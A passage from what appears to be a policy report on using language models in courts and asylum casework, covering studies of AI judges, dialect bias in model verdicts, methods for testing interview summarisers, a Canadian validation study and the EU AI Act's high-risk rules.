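Posner later described a second experiment, about which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This is the best evidence that a model can read a case more accurately than a judge. But both experiments used short, tidy files that researchers had written in English, so they are a poor guide to how a model would read 1,500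 pages of translated evidence.

Language models also do not always follow rules strictly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave leading models hard questions from real cases, along with arguments for each side. Better arguments influenced the models' decisions, as a court would want, but so did the order of the parties and of their arguments, which is legally irrelevant. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning. They labelled fewer than 70% of the items correctly, and logically irrelevant features again influenced their answers. The reasoning models with published weights did worse than some ordinary models of moderate size.

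A judge can't rely on the model's stated reasons to find out what went wrong because, as Posner warns, they may not be what produced the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this by changing the material a model had cited and checking whether its verdict changed. Models often named an authority that their verdict did not depend on, and a model trained specially for legal reasoning relied on its authorities no more than general-purpose models did overall. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, starts from the principle that sound legal reasoning matters more than predicting the court's result. A wrong prediction doesn't always mean bad reasoning, since the facts may be ambiguous or the model may lack context that the judges had.

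### The Polish appeal chamber examination

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating misreading from bad legal work. It tested three models on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then write a judgment on an invented case. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates but, unlike them, could search a database of laws and past rulings. The official jury marked the models' papers.

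GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the multiple-choice questions and Bielik, a small Polish model, 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40%, partly because its provider's usage limits let it answer only 30 questions in time. The jury had expected more than 90%, given the database. All three then failed the written judgment, which required 50 points and no fundamental errors.

| Model | Jury's mark for the judgment | GPT-4o's mark | Jury's mark for use of legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for the same |
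|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The models had little trouble reading the facts. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate at picking out dates, fees, parties and similar details. But the judgment it wrote failed on the law, because it confused the content of a company's bid with the bid's supporting documents and so addressed a legal problem that the case did not contain. Claude cited provisions that do not exist, and Bielik gave its judgment a date earlier than the filing of the appeal.

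A judge who had tested GPT-4.1 only on names and dates could easily have trusted its reasoning too, especially since even the jury at first found the judgments convincing. Asking one model to check another would not have helped here, because GPT-4o, even when given the correct analysis, found almost nothing wrong with the use of legal provisions that the jury had scored at zero.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better, at least on the multiple-choice questions. Polish procurement law is also a narrow subject with less training text than American contract law, but so is asylum law in a small country.

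### Verdicts that shifted with dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models treat defendants differently because of how they speak. The researchers gave models a short text, unrelated to any crime, in either African American English or standard American English, said that the writer was on trial, and asked for a verdict. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for standard American English. In a second test, about a first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard American English.

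In part of the study, the two versions of a text had the same meaning, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. The models showed bias, which a perfectly faithful summary would not have removed. They included GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the larger ones were no less prejudiced about dialect, even though their developers had trained them to avoid openly racist statements. Research from 2025 found similar prejudice about German dialects in newer models. No court is known to ask a model for verdicts on this basis, but the same associations could affect which verbs a model uses in a summary, for example "claims" instead of "says".

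Dialect also causes misreading, by people as well as models. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), certified court reporters in Philadelphia made errors in about 40% of the recorded African American English sentences they transcribed. A speech-recognition tool could make such transcripts more or less accurate, and a court would have to test it on speakers of the dialect to find out.

### What courts could gain

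Judges have practical reasons to use these tools. Posner's lecture cites surveys in which a majority of US federal judges reported at least some use of AI, and the American Arbitration Association has built an AI system intended to make rulings in private disputes faster and much cheaper. When tribunal appeals take more than a year, the delay itself can do serious harm, because evidence goes stale and people wait without knowing whether they can stay. A judge who spends less time on routine case management may have more time for testimony.

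Consistency is a stronger argument for using language models in asylum law than in almost any other field, because results depend so much on which judge hears the case. A model that sets out the same issues in the same order for every judge could reduce that variation without deciding anything. But it would also repeat its omissions in every case, as Corbo warns about courts that all adopt the same system. The benefit therefore depends on someone testing the model's list of issues.

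The most promising use is probably as a second check after the judge has read the file and written a draft. Immigration judges may already ask Copilot whether a draft has missed something the parties raised. In the case of the Iraqi Kurdish mother and daughter, the Court of Appeal overturned a decision because the judge had never ruled on whether the central events happened. A tool that compared the parties' arguments with the draft might well have caught the omission and saved the family much of a two-year wait. If the tool flags something by mistake, the judge loses a few minutes checking it.

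The order matters because of automation bias. Even when used second, the tool helps only if it flags something, because a report that nothing is missing gives the judge little evidence that this is true.

### The rules for judges

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, last revised in October 2025, allows them to use AI to summarise text if they take care that the summary is accurate. The guidance advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for what they sign and must not put confidential material into public chatbots.

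The American federal courts received interim guidance in July 2025, the same month that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. It tells judges to verify AI output and warns against delegating decisions in cases to AI. Individual courts can add their own policies. California's rule requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy covering confidentiality, accuracy and bias, but it applies to judges only when they are doing work other than deciding cases. A separate advisory standard covers their use of AI in deciding cases. The EU's AI Act classifies many judicial uses of AI as high-risk.

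These rules are mostly sensible, but they leave much of the checking to the judge. "Verify the output" is clear advice for a citation, which takes a minute to look up. Verifying a summary of a 600-page bundle could mean anything from checking the names to rereading the whole bundle, and the guidance sets no standard for how much checking is enough.

The rules also differ on what judges should disclose to the parties. Newsom recommends publishing every question put to a model and its answer. The English guidance doesn't generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, on the view that they never had to say which notes or textbooks they used. That view was reasonable when the notes were written by the judge or a clerk. But if a model summarised the evidence, disclosure lets a party ask to see the summary and point out omissions, as Snell's insurer could have done with ChatGPT's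 definition of landscaping.

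## How to test a model for the decision it will inform

Guidance that tells judges to verify a model's output leaves each judge to find out alone how often the model is wrong. A court service or an asylum agency could measure this once, before anyone relies on the model, and tell all its staff the result. Model developers publish many test scores, but nearly all come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models in general.

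### Why a general score does not carry over

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own items, so it predicts how well a model will do on other work only if that work is similar. Few benchmark items resemble the transcript of an asylum interview, which runs to dozens of pages, jumps back and forth in time and records the applicant's answers in an interpreter's words. The applicant's language matters even when the transcript is in English, because an interpreter working from Tigrinya will phrase things differently from one working from Spanish.

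*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the expected one. That works for a date or a multiple-choice letter but not for a two-page summary. It also gives every wrong answer the same weight, even though a caseworker can tolerate a misspelled street name but not a missing death threat.

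Even a benchmark with a title that fits the decision may contain the wrong items. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 benchmarks for items relevant to a stated use. For "writing programming functions", most of the items it found were in Python, and the ranking of the models changed from one subset of items to another. An agency could search the same way for items on interpreted interviews, but would probably find very few.

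In medicine, good test results have sometimes failed to carry over to real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 examples of tools that tested well but disappointed in use. One was a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's own validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases. That system was not a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a closer parallel, a study of more than 300,000 real medical conversations in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

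### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The quality of a summary can't be observed directly either. Only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

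The table applies four common validity checks to an asylum summariser. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines content and predictive validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains convergent and discriminant validity.

| Check | General question | Question for an asylum summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test cover the whole quality, or only the part that is easy to measure? | Does it count missing facts as well as false ones? |
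| Predictive validity | Does the score predict performance in real use? | Do summaries that score badly mislead caseworkers more often? |
| Convergent validity | Do different measures of the same quality agree? | Do the scores agree with the judgment of experienced asylum lawyers? |
| Discriminant validity | Is the score unrelated to things it should not measure? | Does a summary score well merely because it is long? |

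Illingworth found that, in the Home Office's current marking of its asylum summaries, a low score for leaving out important facts cannot make a summary fail. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of omissions, and the marking has weak content validity.

### Choosing the transcripts

An agency should first write down the claim it wants to support, for example that fewer than 5% of summaries in any major language group omit or distort a material fact. The claim determines how many transcripts the test needs and what kind.

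Bean and colleagues warn against convenience sampling, in which testers use whatever is at hand. They give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not show how well the model performs on larger ones. The Home Office pilot had a similar weakness, because the department picked decision-making units that were available.

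A better method is stratified sampling, in which the agency divides its past interviews into groups and draws at random from each. For example, it could take 60 transcripts from each of ten language groups, 600 in all, and make sure that each set of 60 includes political, religious, family violence and sexuality claims. This deliberately gives rare languages a larger share of the test than of the caseload. To estimate the overall error rate, the agency then weights each group's result by its share of the caseload.

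These transcripts test only the summariser. To check whether the English matches what claimants said, the agency also needs the recordings and a second interpreter.

### Listing the facts beforehand

Before anyone runs the model, two experts separately read each transcript and list the facts that could affect the decision, with page numbers. One might be a senior caseworker and the other a lawyer who represents claimants, since they tend to notice different things. They make the lists first because people who have just read a fluent summary tend to judge the transcript by it, and a fact the summary left out can then look unimportant.

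In the invented case of the teacher and the strike, the list might have nine entries, including the threat to take him away, the order of events and his doubt about which service one policeman worked for.

Markers then check whether each listed fact appears in the summary, which reveals omissions, and whether each statement in the summary matches the transcript, which reveals additions and distortions. A summary that omitted only the threat would do well on both checks, with eight of nine facts covered and no false statements, so the scoring also has to reflect how much each error matters.

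A second model could do some of the marking, but only after people have checked a sample of its marks, because GPT-4o marked the Polish exam papers far too generously.

### Weighing errors by severity

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the translation typology described earlier, comes with a scoring method. A common version charges 1 penalty point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The score is

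100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words).

Here are two invented summaries of 1,000 words each.

| | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Major errors | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Critical errors | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty points | | 15 | 27 |
| Score | | 98.5 | 97.3 |

B has three errors and A has eleven, so B ranks higher on a simple count. With the weights applied, A ranks higher, as it should if B's critical error is the missing threat.

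The method has three weaknesses for this purpose. The weights are a convention, and if a critical error carried 10 points instead of 25, B would have 12 penalty points and would win. A score of 97.3 also looks excellent, even for a summary that could cause someone to be denied protection. An agency should therefore publish the counts as well as the score, and fail any summary with a critical error whatever its total. Finally, dividing by the number of words rewards padding, since the same errors lower the score less in a longer summary. Dividing by the number of facts on the experts' list would avoid that.

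The Home Office already has a suitable definition of severity. In the framework that Tuckett reproduces, a minor error would not affect the outcome of a decision, a significant one creates potential risks and needs attention, and a critical one means the outcome may be unreliable. Specialists use these classes to mark caseworkers' decisions and could apply them to summaries almost unchanged.

### Repeated runs and rewording

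If a model omits a particular threat in one run out of five, a test with a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs reduce that chance to 11% (0.8¹⁰). Five runs of each transcript would be a reasonable compromise for the whole test, with more for transcripts whose results differ between runs.

The agency should also vary the input without changing its meaning. It can have an interpreter rephrase some answers, write dates in another format, or move an exchange about the journey from the start of the interview to the end. The list of facts stays the same, so if the summary includes different facts, the model caused the change. Changing only the claimant's nationality would show whether the model switches from "says" to "claims". Bean and colleagues recommend building such variations into a test.

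### The worst group

The agency should report results for each language group and claim type separately, and consider the worst result as well as the average when it decides whether to use the tool. Mondal and Bhardwaj call failing to do this "distributional concealment".

Small groups can have misleadingly high or low failure rates by chance, though. If the model's true failure rate were 5% in all ten languages, each group of 60 transcripts would have three failures on average. But there would be a 56% chance that at least one group had six or more, a measured failure rate of at least 10%. Before concluding that the model is bad at Pashto, the agency should test it on a fresh set of Pashto transcripts. If the second result is also poor, the problem is probably real, and the agency can withhold the tool from those cases while it looks for the cause.

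### Retesting after a change

A result holds only for the model and prompt that produced it. Once the lists of facts exist, testing a new version costs much less, and reusing the same transcripts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a new prompt fixes 30 of the old prompt's failures, causes 12 new ones and changes nothing on the other 558 of the 600 transcripts. If the two prompts were equally good, the 42 changed results would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen by chance in only about one in a hundred tests. The new prompt is better overall, but someone should still read the 12 new failures in case most come from the same language.

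Staff who write prompts will also tailor them to the test transcripts, deliberately or not. The agency should hide some of the transcripts from them and use those only for the final check. If it is comparing several models, it can check whether they rank in the same order on the hidden transcripts as on the open ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) treats this as the weakest check of predictive validity, since the hidden transcripts come from the same caseload. A change in the ranking is a serious warning, even though an unchanged ranking proves little.

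### How many cases are enough

The Home Office's specialists failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked between April and July 2026, or 22%. The standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 203), about 2.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for proportions, gives an interval of 17% to 28%. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, even this small sample makes it very unlikely that the true failure rate is as low as the 9% in the pilot. But outsiders can't confirm that they did, and the pilot used a different standard.

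The interval also doesn't account for the 19 summaries with no published result. If all of them had failed, the rate would be 32%, which is outside the interval, so a few missing results can matter more than sampling error.

Showing that errors are rare takes far more cases than showing that they are common. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that this chance is at most 5%.

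| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

This is why the design above has 60 transcripts for each language. After a single error, the test can no longer rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and the agency would need about 4,700 cases in total to do so. A good model can easily fail a test of 3,000 cases. If its true error rate were 1 in 3,000, it would make at least one error 63% of the time.

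The last row of the table requires 3,000 independent cases, so running 600 transcripts five times each does not satisfy it. Five summaries of one woman's interview reveal very little about how the model would handle other people's. An agency that claims an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for one language needs about 3,000 different interviews in that language. For many languages it will never have that many, so it should not make the claim for those languages.

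### What the Home Office pilot could have detected

The Home Office pilot found no effect of the summary tool on decision quality, but assessors checked only a dip sample of the decisions rather than all 429 logged cases (334 with the tool and 95 without it).

In the year to March 2025, which covers the pilot, Tuckett's figures show that 1,576 of 3,069 sampled decisions (51%) were satisfactory and 210 (6.8%) were in the lowest class, "unsatisfactory and wrong". With group sizes n₁ and n₂, the smallest difference that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

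2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

For p = 0.51 and groups of 334 and 95, this comes to 16 percentage points. The pilot could have been expected to detect a change only if the share of satisfactory decisions had fallen from 51% to about 35%, or the share in the lowest class had risen from under 7% to about 18%. The table shows how well the pilot would have detected more realistic changes.

| Change in decision quality | Chance that the pilot would detect it | Decisions needed in each group for an 80% chance |
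|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory decisions fall from 51% to 46% | 14% | 1,600 |
| Lowest class rises from 6.8% to 8.8% | 8% | 2,800 |
| Lowest class rises by 22 in 10,000 | About 5% | 210,000 |

The last row uses the earlier illustrative estimate of how many wrong outcomes faulty summaries might cause. A 5% chance of detecting that effect is no better than the false-alarm rate the method allows. Even these figures overstate what the pilot could detect, because the comparison group had only 15 caseworkers in each phase, and decisions by the same person resemble one another. The evaluators acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants.

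The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the tool makes decisions slightly worse or slightly better. A larger trial of the same kind would not help much with rare errors, because it would need two groups of 210,000 decisions, together more than the department makes in four years. By then, the department would presumably have changed the model.

### Testing the summary, the reader and the decision

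Errors are much easier to detect in the summaries than in the decisions, because other factors also affect the decisions. But an accurate summary can still lead to worse decisions if caseworkers stop reading the transcript, so the agency also has to test the people who use it.

Testers could use closed cases to measure how often caseworkers catch errors in summaries, so that no claimant is at risk. They would give caseworkers transcripts, each randomly assigned to have no summary, a correct summary, or a summary with a planted material error. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, because a test with only false statements would overestimate how many errors caseworkers catch. About 250 planted errors would be enough to measure a catch rate of around 80% to within five percentage points.

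Planting errors also reduces the number of decisions a test needs, because every case in the group that receives them contains an error, whereas only a few cases do in ordinary work. If a planted error led a quarter of the caseworkers who received it to the wrong outcome, the share of wrong decisions would rise from about 7% to 32%, and about 40 decisions in each group would be enough to detect that increase.

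Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that this kind of result matters more than the quality of the output. They define a tool's utility as the change in what its user can do:

U = C(after) − C(before),

where C is a set of measures of the user's performance. For a caseworker, these might be the material facts noticed, the correctness of the decision and the time taken. They advise against combining the measures into one number, since a large gain in speed could then hide a small loss in accuracy. They also want to know how users perform later without the tool. That is a sensible question about new caseworkers, who may never learn to find their own way through a transcript if they always start from a summary.

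Finally, the agency should follow real decisions through to appeal. Appeal results can reveal individual errors that earlier checks missed, but they can't measure the model's error rate because they cover only contested refusals. At the time of the inspection, the Home Office could not give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes. Tuckett attributes this to a change of computer system, and the department expected to fix the problem by the end of 2025.

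Records that an agency keeps for other reasons are a poor substitute for testing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, argues that operational data can support a claim about a system only if the data collection was designed for that claim. The document check that Norris cited as a safeguard was not designed to find errors in summaries, so passing it many times would not show that the summaries are accurate.

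To make appeals useful, the department would have to keep every summary, record which model and prompt produced it, and note whether the caseworker opened it. It would also need a comparison group. Every caseworker now has the tool, but the department could create a comparison group by withholding summaries from a small random share of cases. This would harm nobody, because those claimants would get the procedure everyone had before April 2026.

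### The Canadian validation study

A good example of people checking a model's reading of refugee cases comes from Canada. In March 2026, a new law denied the usual hearing and appeal to people who claim asylum more than a year after first entering the country. To find out who makes late claims and how those claims fare, Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, had a model read 32,462 published decisions and record whether each claim was late, whether it succeeded and whether it involved gender or sexuality.

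Rehaag used Qwen3.5, an open model that ran on one server at his research centre. He first compared its answers on 600 randomly chosen decisions with those of Claude Fable 5, the most capable public model at the time. He used 300 of the decisions to refine the instructions and held back the other 300 as a check. Excluding cases that turned out not to be refugee reviews, the two models gave the same outcome in 554 of 555 decisions, the same basis for the claim in 96% and the same timing in 91%.

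He then read 100 other decisions himself and found 292 of the model's 293 answers defensible (95% interval: 98.1% to 100%). But only eight of those decisions involved claims that the model had classed as late, so the overall figure was weak evidence of its accuracy on the group that mattered most to his main findings. He therefore drew 25 more decisions from that group and accepted the model's classification in 24 of them. In total, 32 of 33 late classifications were reasonable, with a much wider interval of 84.2% to 99.9%.

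The extra sample shows how often the model was right when it called a claim late, but not how many late claims it missed. The best evidence on misses is the comparison between the models, in which Qwen found 37 (80%) of the 46 late claims that the stronger model had identified. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Checking the statements in a summary likewise shows whether they are right, but not what the summary left out.

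Rehaag did look for omissions at an earlier stage, by reading 50 court decisions that his text filter had excluded. He found one that belonged in the study. He then widened the filter, which let in 1,995 more decisions, and the model classified 397 of them as relevant. An asylum agency could test a search tool the same way, by reading some of the country information that the tool did not retrieve.

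His standard was lenient, as he acknowledges. He accepted any answer that was a reasonable reading, even if he would have answered differently. For 11 of the 84 timing answers in the random sample, he accepted the model's "timely" although he would have answered "unclear". All 84 passed, but at most 73 (87%) would have passed under a stricter standard. He was also the only reviewer, and he knew the study's expected result.

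The results don't transfer directly to asylum interviews. The decisions were finished texts by professional writers, and the model only had to choose from a few fixed categories. The errors also have different consequences. A researcher can still compare the groups if a model misses a fifth of late claims more or less at random, but a caseworker couldn't rely on a tool that missed a fifth of threats. The method does transfer, including publishing the instructions, answers and code so that others can repeat the work. When the model classified 585 of the decisions a second time with identical settings, 94% of its answers on timing stayed the same.

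### Whether testing costs too much

Testing the summary tool would take about 9% of the time it is supposed to save in a year. If two experts each spent two hours on each of 600 transcripts, making the lists would take 2,400 hours. Marking 3,000 summaries at 20 minutes each would take another 1,000. The tool is supposed to save 23 minutes on each of about 96,000 claims a year, or 36,800 hours. A retest would take much less time. The Home Office could reasonably object that its experts should be deciding claims instead of making lists, but if the tool doesn't save enough time to make up for the test, the case for using it was weak to begin with.

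The objection is stronger for a tribunal that hears only a few hundred cases a year, because the test takes about as long no matter how many cases the tool will handle. It could share a test with other tribunals that handle similar cases in the same languages. It could also use the tool only for work where an error would do little harm, such as sorting correspondence.

Computing costs are minor. Rehaag's server processed more than 30,000 decisions in about 17 hours. Most of the expense is paying people who know the subject, and an agency can reduce it by starting with the two or three languages where it expects the worst results. If the model fails there, the agency can stop testing after about 150 transcripts.

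### Whether experts can agree on the right summary

Experts disagree about what a summary should contain. The Home Office's own reviewers did not uphold almost half of the first-stage failures and flags they re-examined. The specialists who coded benchmarks for Bean and colleagues also agreed only moderately on a sample that two of them had read, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

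Experts disagree less when they are asked about single facts. Two lawyers may argue over whether a summary is "useful" but agree that it should include the police threat. Suppose one expert lists 24 facts, the other lists 22, and 18 appear on both lists. A summary that omits one of the 18 has a clear fault. If it omits one of the ten that only one expert listed, the agency can report this separately and ask a third expert whether the fact could have affected the decision.

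The overlap also gives an estimate of how many facts both experts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The same method gives an estimate of 24 × 22 ÷ 18, or about 29 material facts in the transcript. The two lists contain 28 different facts, so about one is missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because experts tend to overlook the same subtle points.

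Experts will still disagree about some facts, which limits how precise the test can be. If two competent lawyers differ on 10% of the facts, a model that omits 3% of the facts on their combined list may be no worse than either of them, but one that omits 20% of the facts both lawyers listed is clearly worse. When experts can't agree at all on what is material in a type of claim, no short summary can be relied on to include it, and the caseworker will have to work from the transcript.

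## Who is responsible when a general-purpose model is put to a high-risk use

OpenAI probably could not have tested GPT-4o on the Home Office's interview transcripts, because they are confidential. The Home Office might expect a company that sells to governments to know how well its model summarises. If each relies on the other to do the testing, nobody checks whether the summaries leave out threats described in the interviews.

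The law usually assigns this kind of responsibility according to a product's intended purpose, which is the use the supplier says it is for. A company that sells bathroom scales has to make them accurate enough for weighing people, and a pharmacist who weighs medicine on them does so at his own risk. A general-purpose model has no such purpose. Its maker tests it on mathematics, programming and general questions, then sells it for almost anything customers want.

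The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in stages, also relies on intended purpose. It places most duties on the provider, the body that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service. It places fewer on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. An asylum agency can easily be both, even if it thinks of itself only as a deployer.

### When an agency becomes the provider

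Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents a general-purpose system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and advertising promote them.

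If the provider does exclude high-risk uses, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties under Article 25(1)(c). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that this can happen to an organisation that develops nothing and only uses an off-the-shelf tool for a high-risk purpose.

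The table applies these rules to some likely situations.

| Situation | Likely provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| A company sells software for assessing asylum claims | The company |
| An agency writes its own prompt and builds a tool on a rented model | The agency, under the ordinary definition |
| An agency adopts a chatbot whose maker clearly excludes migration work | The agency, under Article 25(1)(c) |
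| An agency adopts a chatbot whose maker advertises it for any task | The maker, on the Commission's reading |
| A caseworker uses a chatbot although the agency forbids it | Unclear |

The fourth row could change, because the guidelines are a draft and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

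### The uses on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 7, on migration, asylum and border control, covers lie detectors and similar tools, as well as systems that assess the risk a traveller poses, help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications, or detect or identify people. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

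A system stays on this list even if a human makes the decision. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems under the Act, not as a reason to classify them differently. The Home Office mainly defends its tools by saying that a caseworker always decides. In the EU, that defence would therefore not settle whether the tools are high-risk.

The list leaves out most text that comes from the parties. A lawyer's drafting tool falls outside point 8(a) because a lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. The same should be true for a witness like YR, who translated his letter with ChatGPT. But a tool used by a court-appointed expert can fall within point 8(a).

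### The exemption for preparatory work

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for instance by predicting how reliable an applicant is.

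The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must record its reasons before the system goes into service and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified registration but kept the requirement. But under Article 49(4), entries for migration and asylum systems go into a non-public section, so a refugee lawyer could not look up whether an agency had exempted its summary tool, or on what grounds.

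A national supervisor can demand the written assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But once a system meets one of the four conditions, nobody has to judge its risk separately, so the definition of "preparatory" matters a great deal. The European Commission says the task must come before the actual assessment and its output must pose very little risk to that assessment. The Commission also wants authorities to read the exemption narrowly.

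### An interview summary

The best argument for exempting an interview summary is that the Commission's draft explicitly lists it as a preparatory task. The draft's example is a system that produces "neutral summaries for the file" without suggesting outcomes or next steps. The caseworker also still has the transcript, and clerks have long prepared outlines for decision-makers.

The counterargument is that a summary can easily influence the result, for instance by omitting the threat to take the teacher away. The Commission also counts "prioritising issues" as a material influence on a decision, and reducing 50 pages to two requires giving some facts priority over others. Elsewhere, the draft refers to "non-prioritised" summaries, but such a summary would be nearly as long as the interview.

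The European Commission's draft would deny the exemption to a system that introduces elements the applicant never stated. That covers the invented word "armed", but the draft has no equivalent sentence about omissions, which are the more common error in medical summaries. It is also unclear whether occasional errors count, because classification depends on what the provider intends, and no provider intends its model to invent things. If they do count, hardly any language model could qualify, but otherwise the condition excludes very few systems. A sensible compromise would be to grant the exemption only where the provider has tested the system and found both additions and material omissions to be rare.

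Without such a test, the case against exemption seems stronger the more caseworkers use the summary instead of rereading the interview. A summary that only helps a clerk send the file to the right team is much easier to call preparatory.

### A translation

Translation is easier to justify as preparatory work than summarization is, because a translator is supposed to convey everything and does not choose which facts matter. The Commission's draft also lists the translation of interview transcripts as preparatory. Agencies have long treated interpreters as separate from the officials who make the decisions.

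But the translation may be the only version of the interview that the caseworker can read. In its discussion of complaints, the European Commission lists interpretation among the things that can affect whether a decision was fair.

Translation clearly meets the first part of the definition, because it comes before the assessment, but it meets the second part, posing little risk to the assessment, only if someone involved can check it. A machine translation of a Spanish letter meets both parts if the officer reads Spanish, while a machine translation of an interview in a language that nobody in the office reads meets only the first.

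### A search tool

The Act lists searching as an example of preparatory work, and looking up general information about a country does not involve evaluating a particular applicant. The Commission accepts, for example, a tool that gives officials references to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines.

The British search tool does more than this, because it writes an answer. According to the European Commission, point 7(c) covers assistance that analyses country information, if the analysis matters to the merits. For courts, the Commission distinguishes a tool that retrieves sources from one that resolves an ambiguity in them or draws a legal conclusion. Applying that distinction here, a list of paragraphs about police protection in Morocco would be preparatory, but the sentence "the police protect women from violent husbands" probably would not be, especially if the caseworker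 had typed in the applicant's circumstances.

Agencies could have the tool return only passages. That would make the classification easier, but the tool could still miss a relevant paragraph.

### Combinations and comparisons

The Commission assesses several tools as a single system where their joint output materially influences a decision, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting one assistant into narrower tools. A summariser, a search tool and a letter-drafter inside one program would almost certainly count as high-risk together. Tools can keep their exemptions if they are genuinely independent, but whether two tools that the same caseworker uses on the same claim are independent is open to argument.

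The European Commission would exempt a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's earlier and later statements, provided that it does not label them as credibility problems. This exemption deserves more suspicion than it gets. If software translated one of the statements, the tool would highlight a change from "my boss" to "my father" whether the applicant or the software caused it, and the caseworker would be left to label it a credibility problem.

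The high-risk list has some odd boundaries for court software. Software that transcribes hearings falls outside it, although the Commission accepts that transcription mistakes may affect fundamental rights. Software that also summarises the key arguments may be covered. A tool that builds a timeline from the evidence is not, even though a mistake in the order of events can be material.

The Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft has not addressed, and this exemption is easier to defend.

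### What the high-risk rules would require

Article 15 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state its accuracy measures in the instructions, but sets no numerical threshold. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. Data Protection Report wrote in May 2026 that only three standards were available even in draft, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. The provider of an asylum summariser therefore has no official method for counting omissions.

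Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes helping them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to competent, trained staff, monitor the system, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. This last duty would be a substantial change from the British practice of not telling claimants.

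Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is affected, what could go wrong, who oversees the system and how people can complain. Since the 2026 amendments, an agency may reuse parts of its data protection assessment, but that assessment often focuses on who can see personal data and may not address whether a summary preserves the order of events.

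Providers of asylum and court systems mostly check their own compliance. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessor. An agency that becomes a provider would therefore certify its own tool.

### What applies now

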